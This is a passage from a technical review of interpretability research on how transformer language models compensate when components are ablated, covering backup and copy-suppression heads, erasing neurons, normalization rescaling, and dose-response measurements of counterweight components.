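|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.17 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1.11 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.75 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 0.09 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.07 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.07 |

The last column leaves out the ablated heads and two heads that suppress the answer. In the smallest model, those two heads account for most of the repair.

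The three smaller models overcorrected, favoring the right name slightly more after the damage than before. From 2.8 billion parameters upward, more than half of the loss reached the output. The change is closer to a step than to a steady decline, but with only one trained model of each size, we can't tell how much of the step is due to size. Gupta and colleagues' error ranges cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models.

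Some heads in the larger models still respond to the ablation, although the net change across the unablated heads is small. Gupta and colleagues selected the heads that increased their contribution most, held them at their outputs from the intact run, and repeated the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, holding 34 heads fixed increased the loss by 0.30, about four times the net change of 0.07. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same procedure increased the loss by 0.84, compared with a net change of 0.09. The responding heads therefore protect the answer in large models too. Other heads may change in the opposite direction and cancel much of the benefit, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

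Results from other model families show that size only partly explains how much a model repairs. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues removed so many name-copying heads that the model should on average have preferred the wrong name if nothing else had changed, but it still preferred the right one. In Meta's OPT family, they damaged name-copying heads by storing their weights at low precision. The network restored 59 percent of the lost contribution in the model with 125 million parameters and 2 percent in the one with 6.7 billion. When they set heads to zero instead, both models still repaired a substantial amount.

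It is unclear whether the 32 percent repair in Pythia-6.9B conflicts with the 70 percent in the Chinchilla model, which is about the same size. The Pythia experiment removed selected heads on a task about names and measured the difference between two logits. The Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers during factual recall and measured one logit, and its 70 percent comes from the layers where compensation was strongest. The percentage seems to depend on the task and the type of damage at least as much as on the number of parameters.

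### Beyond the next token's logit

Both of the original studies count only what components add directly to the score of one token. McGrath and colleagues point out that their measure therefore cannot show whether attention layer 20, when it makes up for layer 18, restores only the answer's score or also restores information that layer 18 would have passed on to later layers.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that relying on direct effects has also biased the search for compensating components. A component's direct effect is a worse guide to its role the further the component is from the output, and they say this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They instead altered a later component, let everything after it respond, and measured how much the model's answer changed. They did this both before and after damaging an earlier component.

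Ahmad and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with seven to nine billion parameters, judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they take on the opposite statement reduced the model's margin for the correct verdict by 53 to 57 percent, even though many later components shifted in a way that opposed the damage. Three of the four compensating neurons they feature are in the last few layers of their models. They chose candidates by the words each neuron promotes or suppresses at the output, which may favor late components.

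*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied layers' outputs without reference to any particular answer. It compared the outputs of neighboring layers over about 100,000 tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity as low as −0.1.

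Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was reacting to the first by varying how much of the first layer's output reached it, from none to twice the normal amount. The second layer wrote in the opposite direction, with a strength that grew roughly linearly with the amount it received. When it received none, its output reversed and pointed partly in the direction of what was missing. This looks like compensation in the residual stream itself, although they caution that such an extreme intervention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The pattern can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 is one of the two families in which they did not find it, and researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small.

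*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair at a finer scale, between individual attention scores, with examples from Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of one to three billion parameters. The amount of repair can also change as a model is trained further. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measured it for name mover 9.9 using Rushing and Nanda's formula, and found that it increased steadily until it changed abruptly.

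None of these studies measured self-repair in a frontier-size model. The largest model for which they report how much of a lost logit contribution the network restores is Pythia-12B. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, but measured something different. It skipped one layer at a time on math problems and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed relative to their normal size. Those outputs changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, even though the second-half layers mattered just as much for the prediction.

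The weak response of later layers doesn't rule out substantial repair in a large model's second half. Csordás and colleagues measured the change in a layer's whole output, a vector with thousands of dimensions, but the logit of any one answer depends on a single direction in that space. A layer could change its output by a few percent overall and still restore much of the answer's logit. In the Chinchilla model, the most predictable compensation did occur in the second half, after the ablation of layer 23 of 32.

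## Suppressing components that relax when their target is removed

Removing a component's output does little damage if a later component was already cancelling most of it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a component P adds x to a token's logit, and a later component N subtracts 0.7x in response to P's output. Setting P's output to zero also makes N's contribution zero, so the logit drops by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x. McGrath and colleagues' toy model has the same partial erasure.

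When P is ablated, N stops cancelling P's output, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Their definition of erasure requires a causal link from P to N. Suppose some earlier component drives both P and N, and N does not depend on P. After the ablation, N still subtracts 0.7x, so the logit goes from 0.3x to −0.7x, falling by the full x. To establish erasure, N's contribution must therefore be negative in the intact model and also shrink when P's output is removed.

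McGrath and colleagues saw this happen in whole MLP layers. Later work traced it to particular attention heads and neurons.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

The best-understood case is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. McDougall and colleagues studied it on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and named its main behavior copy suppression. They illustrate the mechanism with the words "All's fair in love and":

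1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text. They write this prediction into the residual stream at "and".
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. The probability of "love" falls, and that of "war" rises.

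Head 10.7 attends to a word in the text, as a name mover does, but it lowers that word's score instead of raising it. This often helps the model. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the score for repeating "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

McDougall and colleagues checked how typical such cases are by sampling from the 5 percent of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80 percent of the sample, a single token from the text was among the ten that the stream predicted most strongly, the two that the head attended to most, and the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

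The head improves predictions on average, but it worsens them almost as often as it improves them. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers also worsen more than a quarter of predictions.

### Evidence from the weights

The second and third steps make predictions about the head's weights, which McDougall and colleagues could test without running the model on any text.

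For the third step, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would lower most. On real text, this was true in 78.24 percent of the cases where the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". The head also lowers close relatives of the attended token, sometimes more than the token itself. For example, when it attends to "prisons", it may lower "prison" most.

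For the second step, they built a query from each token's unembedding vector, which earlier layers add to the residual stream when predicting that token. They compared this query with the keys of all tokens, and the token's own key was the best match in 95.72 percent of cases.

GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so this result could also arise if the head simply matched every token with earlier copies of itself. McDougall and colleagues checked this by building the query from the model's representation of a token it has read, instead of one it predicts. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head's attention depends more on the predicted token than on the current one.

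### How much of the head this explains

A head's weights show what it can do, but not how much of its behavior on real text comes from a given mechanism. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained.

A head's output at one position is a sum of contributions, one from each token it attends to. They kept the contributions from the 5 percent of these tokens that the stream predicted most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part along that token's unembedding direction, and only if it lowered the token's score. In the example, this leaves little besides the head's reduction of the score for "love".

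They compared predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. Let D₁ be the average divergence from the intact model when the head can do only copy suppression, and D₂ the divergence when mean ablation removes its direct effect altogether. Then

share of effect preserved = 1 − D₁/D₂ = 76.9 percent

In the 1 percent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the share was 88.1 percent.

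The 76.9 percent figure depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues obtained 45 percent when they used the average absolute change in the model's prediction error instead of the KL divergence. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, though none scored as high as head 10.7, so the figure needs a baseline above zero.

The procedure is also limited because it uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention from only the predicted tokens' unembedding directions, they preserved just 25 percent of the effect. Including related tokens and fitting a correction for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61 percent. The head's output is therefore better understood than what determines where it attends.

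### What the negative heads do when the name movers are gone

In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream at the last word. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, then attend to "Mary" and lower its score, though not by enough to change the answer. McDougall and colleagues tested whether this attention depends on the name movers. They replaced the name movers' output with output from a sentence about other people, but only in the input to the negative heads. The heads then attended to the two names almost equally, with a remaining difference in attention weight of 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

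Removing the name movers therefore also removes most of the push against "Mary". To compare this with other sources of repair, McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed directly to the logit difference before and after the removal. They defined a head's share of self-repair as

share = (contribution after − contribution before) / (sum of the same change over all later heads)

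Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the later heads together gain 2.0, and that the two negative heads among them go from −1.50 to −0.72. These two heads account for 0.78 of the gain, or 39 percent, which is the share McDougall and colleagues measured for them. Their contributions can stay negative throughout, as in this example, because suppressing the right answer less counts as repair.

The 39 percent is a share of the net change across attention heads on a single task. If some heads contribute less after the removal, the denominator shrinks and the other heads' shares grow. The result still helps explain why the eight backup heads supplied only about half of the repair in Gong and colleagues' later measurements.

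Negative and backup heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways, and they also have opposite effects on the names they attend to. As a result, both favor "Mary" more once the name movers are gone:

| | While the name movers write "Mary" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to "Mary" more and lower its score | Attend to "Mary" less and lower its score less |
| Backup heads | Attend to "Mary" less and add little to its score | Attend to "Mary" more and add more to its score |

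Backup heads and negative heads also differ in which parts of the name movers' output they respond to. Backup heads depend mostly on the part that has no direct effect on the logit of "Mary", while negative heads also depend on the part that does. When McDougall and colleagues added more of the part with the direct effect to the negative heads' query input, the heads attended to "Mary" more. But the part with no direct effect contributed slightly more to how much head 10.7 attended to "Mary" over "John", so the negative heads also respond to more than the strength of the prediction.

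The same mechanism lets one negative head compensate for the loss of the other. Once 10.7 has lowered a token's score, the stream predicts that token less strongly, and 11.10 attends to it less. If an experimenter removes 10.7, the prediction stays strong, and 11.10 suppresses it more. Here, self-repair restores suppression of a token. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the route through 11.10 explains up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error, though they found little effect on the KL divergence.

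Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small and on text other than sentences about names. In GPT-2 medium, two heads stood out in the weight test for the second step, and both were among the three most negative heads on the Mary-and-John task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker examples in the Pythia models. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying gives the right answer, head 10.7 worked against the correct token more than any other head in GPT-2 small.

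### When suppressing heads develop

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces such heads. The heads may keep the model from becoming overconfident. In GPT-2 small, removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They may instead correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. Or they may counteract a side effect of using the same vectors for input and output, which tends to make a model repeat the current token. The last theory can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models use separate vectors and still have some copy suppression.

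To examine the second theory, researchers can compare saved versions of a model from different points in training and see how copying and suppression develop. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for three Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. Early in training, all three models for a period favor the wrong, repeated name. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chooses the right name only 32 percent of the time.

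Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that copy "John" at this stage. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages moved the logit difference toward "Mary" by 0.80 in the smallest model. They also found the head that most supports the right name at the end of training, which it does by lowering the score of "John", and traced its behavior back through training. At the low point, this head gave the second "John" less than 1 percent of its attention and had almost no effect on that name's score. A thousand training steps later, it gave the second "John" 85 percent of its attention.

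Copying the head's final weights into the early model, with everything else unchanged, closed 35 percent of the gap between the early and final logit differences in the 160-million-parameter model, 68 percent in the 410-million-parameter model and 41 percent in the one-billion-parameter model.

The order fits the theory that suppression corrects earlier copying but doesn't prove it, because, as Dahiya and Blondin point out, the training data could also produce this order. Their suppressing heads lower the wrong name and so help on this task, whereas GPT-2 small's negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the right one. They did not test whether the suppressing heads relax when the copying heads are removed, so the experiment is evidence about how suppression arises but not about how much self-repair it produces.

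### Single neurons that erase

MLP layers also contain erasing components, but the contribution of a whole layer can hide them. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda measured these effects in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They resample-ablated head 10.11, which comes just before that layer, on text from the Pile. They selected the 2 percent of tokens on which the layer repaired the most and, for each one, identified the neuron whose contribution had risen most.

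In most cases, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, an effect called anti-erasure. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit. An experimenter who measured only the layer would see its contribution increase, but would miss that much of the increase came from a neuron lowering the logit less.

A few neurons often do much of this repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models, using the tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest, and measured what fraction of that effect each neuron in the last layer restored. In Llama-7B, whose last layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired most restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. They also report, without giving a figure, that the top few neurons could often account for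 most of the layer's repair.

The neurons that repair differ from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token, and no neuron was among the ten on more than 16 percent of tokens. Within a prompt, the same neurons tended to recur. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection with suppression neurons, which other researchers had found to lower the scores of groups of related tokens. Such a neuron would take part only when the head had raised a token in its group. The variation across prompts makes it hard to make a fixed list of a model's erasing neurons, whereas the negative heads of GPT-2 small are the same two on every Mary-and-John sentence.

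Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of the neurons in the last layer hardly change when they ablate a head. The other 40 percent change a little, some up and some down, and these changes largely cancel. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the layer restores 0.5 of it. Ten neurons could restore 0.8 between them while thousands of others take away 0.3. The ten would account for 160 percent of the layer's repair, so a few neurons can account for a large share of the repair even when many others are active.

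Selecting the largest of thousands of small changes also favors a striking result, because the largest will stand out even if they have no common cause. A neuron that happened to be strongly negative before the ablation also has more room to rise. A comparison with the largest changes expected by chance would show how much this matters. Not every top neuron is an eraser. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron had typically been lowering the correct token, while in the other three models this was true at most of the top ranks.

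### How much of a model pushes against its own answer

Negative heads and erasing neurons are individual examples. Oskin measured the total opposition to the predicted token by splitting its logit into contributions from single neurons and attention channels (the individual dimensions of a head's output). Across 18 models, the contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favor, or about 80 in favor and 70 against for a net of 10. In Oskin's main model, which has GPT-2 small's architecture, the opposition was twenty times the net.

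If even a modest part of this opposition eased after an ablation, it could compensate for a large loss. Oskin found substantial compensation in the main model. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction lowered its logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions.

But most of the opposition doesn't seem to target particular tokens the way head 10.7 does. Oskin tested this with pairs of positions that had the same last four tokens but different confident predictions because the earlier text differed. If suppression were how an answer got rejected, the token that won at one position should have met unusual opposition at the position where it lost. But its ratio of negative to positive contributions was within 0.02 of the ratio for another candidate token. The losing token still received a positive net contribution in at least 95 percent of pairs,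 and it lost because the components supporting the winner contributed more.

Oskin also removed the eight components that pushed hardest against the losing token. That token's score rose about as much as the other candidate's did under the same treatment, and the prediction switched to the losing token in only 8 to 26 percent of pairs. Oskin therefore regards the opposing contributions mainly as a by-product of carrying information between layers and keeping the residual stream organized. Much of the opposition is also constant for each component, so it can't relax when an earlier output is removed.

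These results don't contradict copy suppression, because the two studies looked for different things. Head 10.7 acts when the stream strongly predicts a word that is already in the text, and Oskin did not specifically select positions where this happens. Oskin also divided each head into 64 channels, so a whole head's combined effect would appear as many smaller terms. Ahmad and colleagues did find opposition tied to specific earlier signals that changes with those signals at a fixed rate.

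The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much self-repair comes from suppressors relaxing. Estimating that requires measuring how the negative contributions change after an ablation, as McDougall and colleagues did for two heads and Rushing and Nanda did for the neurons of a few layers. Oskin's 42 to 50 percent covers the whole response, including any components that contribute more after the ablation and any rescaling by the final normalization layer.

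## Rescaling by the final normalization layer

Self-repair can occur even if no later head or neuron responds to an ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head, held all later heads and MLP layers at their normal outputs, and let only the normalization factor adjust to the altered residual stream. The loss was noticeably smaller than when they also held that factor fixed. This surprised them because they had expected heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repair.

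### Why removing a head amplifies the rest

The only nonlinear step in the final normalization layer is dividing by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Researchers can merge the other steps, such as subtracting the stream's mean, into the neighboring weight matrices. RMSNorm, the variant used in Llama models, also divides by such a factor.

If r is the final stream and c is the output of a head, removing c changes the length as follows:

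|r − c|² = |r|² − 2 r · c + |c|²

Removing the head shortens the stream whenever r · c is more than half of |c|², which means the head's output pointed roughly in the same direction as the stream. Suppose the stream has length 100, the head's output has length 10, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. Removing the head shortens the stream to about 97.5. The layer then divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream contributes 2.6 percent more to the logits.

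Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is common because components often produce similar outputs. The alignment should be strongest when a head has a large direct effect, since other components are then probably predicting the same token.

### The formula

The simplest case is a head with no later attention or MLP layer to respond to it. Let u be the unembedding direction of the right token, and let S and S′ be the normalization factors before and after the ablation. The old logit is (r · u)/S. If the ablation changes the head's output by Δc, then

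new logit = ((r + Δc) · u)/S′ = (S/S′) × (old logit + Δc · u/S)

The last term, Δc · u/S, is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old factor. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the old logit is 15, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and self-repair is 0.29.

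This repair is 2 percent of the 14.5 logits that remain, so it depends mainly on how strongly the rest of the model supports the answer rather than on the head's contribution. Normalization alone can therefore overcorrect. If removing a head with a direct effect of only 0.2 shortened the stream by the same amount, the repair would be about 0.30 and the logit would rise by 0.10.

Rushing and Nanda shift the logits to average zero because the first term depends on where zero lies. The rescaling also changes the gap between two tokens' logits. With a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 grows by 0.2. The rescaling can restore some of the model's confidence in its top answer, but it can't bring back an answer that has fallen to second place, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

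### Measurements in Pythia-160M

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, a head they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 in 90.66 percent of cases under resample ablation, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zero ablation probably has the strongest effect because it also deletes the constant part of the head's output.

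Head 11.2 is in the model's last layer, where only normalization can compensate for the loss of a head. Rushing and Nanda found cases in this layer where zero-ablating the head raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

The rescaling is large enough to make this plausible. Zero-ablating a last-layer head can reportedly reduce the norm of the residual stream by around 5 percent, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.05. With an old logit of 15 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the formula gives a rise of about 0.26. But for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scaling factor by about as much as the other two ablation methods did.

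### The estimate of 30 percent

When the ablated head is not in the last layer, later components also respond to the ablation, so their contribution to self-repair has to be separated from that of normalization. Rushing and Nanda measured how much the direct effect of every later head and MLP layer changed, always using the normalization factor from the intact run. They subtracted the sum of these changes from total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalization.

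They then expressed this remainder as a percentage of the ablated head's direct effect. To reduce the influence of extreme values, they used only selected tokens and limited the percentages to between 0 and 100. With these choices, the average was around 30 percent in many layers of most of the models.

Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional, meaning that it shows the effect exists and matters but isn't a precise measurement. On many tokens, the repair from normalization was larger than the head's entire direct effect, and all of these count as 100 percent because of the upper limit. An average of 30 percent could therefore mean that normalization fully offsets the loss on about 30 percent of tokens and does little on the others. The lower limit raises the average, because tokens on which normalization made the loss worse count as zero.

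The paper is also inconsistent about what the 30 percent is a share of. The calculation divides by the head's direct effect, but the discussion describes the result as a share of self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and the network repairs 0.6, with 0.3 coming from normalization, then normalization's share is 30 percent by the first definition and 50 percent by the second.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also found a large effect, using a different measurement. They subtracted each attention head's output from GPT-2 small's final residual stream and compared the change in the right token's logit with and without recomputing the normalization factor. No component could respond to the subtraction, which is the situation the formula describes. On 1,000 text sequences, the two results differed on average by 49 percent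 of the typical size of the effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. That figure counts differences in both directions, so it isn't an estimate of repair, but it shows that a direct effect computed with a fixed factor can be far from the actual effect of removing the head's output at the end of the network.

### Why later estimates are smaller

Two studies from 2026 found a much smaller role for normalization. Gupta and colleagues set ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL to zero on the Mary-and-John task, and the network restored 0.97 logits of the difference between the two names. Of this, 0.32 came from suppressing heads, which suppressed less, and 0.51 from the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. Normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so, about 14 percent of the repair. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, however many heads they removed, and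 when they removed more than about 140, it slightly increased the damage.

These experiments used zero ablation, which should favor a large effect. The share is small at least partly because Gupta and colleagues measured a logit difference, which in the intact GPT-2 XL is only about 4.6. The same rescaling has very different effects on different quantities, as these made-up values for a ratio of 1.03 illustrate:

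| Quantity measured | Value before rescaling | Change from rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right name | 15 | +0.45 |
| Its lead over the wrong name | 4 | +0.12 |
| Contribution of a neuron that opposes the answer | −0.5 | −0.015 |

If the ablated heads had contributed 1.0 to both the right name's logit and its lead, normalization would recover 45 percent of the loss in the logit and 12 percent of the loss in the lead.

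Ahmad and colleagues measured something closer to the table's third row. In their experiments on judging statements true or false, they altered the neurons that carry the verdict and measured how much the contribution of a later, compensating neuron changed. They then calculated how much of that change rescaling could explain. If a neuron contributes E in the intact model and the ratio S/S′ is g, rescaling alone would change its contribution by

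(g − 1) × E

Rescaling's largest measured share of the change was 4.5 percent, for a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that contributed −2.86 on true statements. After the strongest alteration, g was 0.890, so rescaling alone would produce a change of (0.890 − 1) × −2.86 = 0.315. The actual change was 6.94.

In six of the twelve cases they list for three such neurons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. For example, one neuron in Gemma 2 contributed −0.72 to the correct verdict on false statements. The alteration shortened the stream, so normalization amplified everything in it by 8 percent, which should have made the contribution slightly more negative. Instead, it rose to about +0.6. Multiplying by a positive factor can't reverse a sign, so the neuron or the components it acts through must have changed what they computed.

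The type of intervention also matters. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the verdict neurons' values with those from the opposite statement, or pushed them up to four times as far in that direction, rather than deleting them. This first shortens the stream, because the new signal opposes what is already there, but a large enough push lengthens it, which is how g fell to 0.890 in the Qwen example. They accept that deletion usually shortens the stream and say their result doesn't apply to it. The 4.5 percent therefore doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, since it describes a single neuron's response to a different kind of intervention.

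The choice of normalization factor can also hide the rescaling. Gupta and colleagues used the intact run's factor for every component, so rescaling appeared as a separate term. Gong and colleagues used the ablated run's factor when they measured how much GPT-2 small's backup heads contribute after the loss of the name movers, which spreads the rescaling across all the heads' contributions. However, rescaling can't explain most of the increase they found. For rescaling alone to raise the backups' combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, the residual stream would have to shrink to about a third of its length.

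### Freezing the factor

Freezing normalization separates rescaling from other responses more directly. The experimenter records the normalization factors from an intact run and reuses them in the ablated run. Rushing and Nanda recommend either doing this or avoiding zero ablation.

Gong and colleagues tested a method that looks for backup heads by measuring how much more each head matters once the name movers are removed. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head. Freezing the scaling factors in every normalization layer of GPT-2 small, not just the final one, raised this probability from 0.941 to 0.983. When they also froze the means that the layers subtract, it was 0.978.

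The known backups kept 81 percent of their average increase in importance when the factors were frozen. For the other heads, the average change went from about zero to clearly negative. Rescaling had apparently made heads in general look more important after the ablation, because it amplifies what they write. The method squares the size of a head's effect, so amplifying that effect by 2 percent raises the head's score by about 4 percent. Freezing removed this general increase and made the backups stand out more, which is strong evidence that rescaling did not create the backups.

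How much rescaling an experiment controls for depends on which normalization factors it freezes. Each attention and MLP layer has its own normalization layer, so shortening the residual stream early in the network also amplifies the remaining signals in the inputs to later components, which may then change their outputs. Freezing all the factors removes these responses, but freezing only the final one leaves them in place, and they look like ordinary repair by heads or MLP layers.

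Neither version stops later components from responding to what is missing from the stream. After the name movers are ablated, a backup head can still attend more to "Mary", and a negative head can still suppress "Mary" less. Freezing also combines a stream from one run with a normalization factor from another, a pairing the model would normally never produce.

Freezing the final normalization factor can remove responses that the model actively computes. Some neurons regulate confidence largely by changing the length of the residual stream. When they write more, the stream gets longer, so the final layer divides by a larger number and all differences between logits shrink. If such a neuron writes less after an ablation, the model becomes more confident, and subtraction of the kind Rushing and Nanda used would attribute much of this change to normalization, even though the neuron caused it.

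Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by training GPT-2 models to work without the division. They replaced it with a fixed number in one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement, because replacing all the layers at once ruined it. The resulting models predicted text only slightly worse than the originals, and the confidence neurons no longer had an effect. Direct effects in these models are exact, and ablation can't cause rescaling. However, the fine-tuned models differ internally from the originals, so Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them to draw conclusions about ordinary GPT-2.

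## Whether compensating parts switch on or were already pushing back

If a later component contributes more after an ablation, it may be a dormant backup that switches on when an earlier signal disappears. It may instead push against that signal in every run, in which case the ablation only removes what it was pushing against.

In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, a later component that acts as a replacement contributes nothing in the intact model, while one that acts as an eraser contributes a negative amount. This test can fail if the component also receives other information that favors the answer, because its support for the answer can cancel its opposition to the earlier signal and make it look dormant.

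Fully ablating the earlier component gives only one measurement to compare with the intact model. Suppose a later component contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.5 after the ablation. Its contribution may rise steadily as the earlier signal weakens, reaching 0.25 when half the signal is left, or it may stay at 0 until most of the signal is gone and then jump. Both possibilities fit the two measurements, so distinguishing them requires measuring the later component's contribution when the earlier signal is only partly removed.

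Ahmad and colleagues ran such tests and concluded that compensation comes from a fixed coupling between components, already present in the intact model. They propose this coupling as the single mechanism that Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely to exist.

### Measuring damage by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues used the four models and the true-or-false task described earlier. Each true statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. Their score was the average logit of several spellings of the correct verdict minus the same average for the wrong verdict.

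In Llama 3 one neuron accounts for much of the verdict, and in each of the other three models two neurons do, out of hundreds of thousands in each model. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement lowered the score by between 52.7 percent (Llama 3) and 56.6 percent (Mistral). These are net figures, because later components could still change their outputs in response. On average, the models still favored the right verdict after the replacement.

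The verdict neurons take different values on the two statements of a pair, which makes it possible to measure damage on a scale. Let a be a neuron's value on the statement the model is judging, a′ its value on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to some other value v then amounts to a dose of

dose = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its original value and its value on the partner statement, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model received. At −1 it takes its value on the partner statement, so it signals the wrong verdict as strongly as it normally signals the right one. Doses below −1 push it further in that direction than the partner statement does.

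At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. They replaced a component's value with the one it takes on the partner statement at the same dose, let the rest of the network run, and recorded the drop in the score as the component's contribution, E. E is positive if the component supports the right verdict at that dose and negative if it opposes it. Unlike a direct effect, E includes the component's effects through other components.

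### A straight-line response

For doses between +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues describe the contribution with a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

The first term, "own", is the component's contribution at dose 0. At that dose the verdict neurons have the same value on both statements, so any information about the right verdict in the component's contribution must have come by other routes. The slope γ measures how strongly the component is coupled to the verdict neurons. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which works against the verdict neurons' signal and contributes more as that signal weakens. A component with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

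They chose the components to test from the weights alone, picking those that most strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity in any language. The verdict neurons could influence 81 of them, two thirds of which were single neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81: 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

Ahmad and colleagues say that these 68 follow the law, but the test they used to count them checks only whether a slope exists, so a component that jumps from one level to another would also pass. They tested separately whether the response is a straight line, by fitting each line on doses +1, 0 and −1 and comparing its predictions with the models' results at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's range. Depending on the model, the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance at the new doses.

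In the strongest counterweight of each model, no result was off the line by more than 7.2 percent of the range, and a sudden switch would have produced much larger errors. The straight lines are only an approximation, though, and a slightly curved line through the same three points predicted the new doses with about a sixth of the squared error. For one strong counterweight in Mistral, the straight line predicted the new doses no better than a constant would have. Below −1, most responses flatten out, and only ten of the 68 components stay on their line.

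The argument against switches also has a gap, because the predictions concern averages over hundreds of statements. If a component switches on abruptly but at a different dose for each statement, and those doses are spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average response is a straight line. Ruling this out would require testing the shape of the response on individual statements.

The weights provide some independent support for a standing coupling. Each verdict neuron writes a fixed vector into the residual stream, and each later component reads the stream with fixed weights. Ahmad and colleagues found that the slope tended to be steeper when the vector and the reading weights matched more closely, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't show the slope's sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlated about as well with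 a component's contribution in the intact model, so it isn't specific to compensation.

### Components that only look dormant

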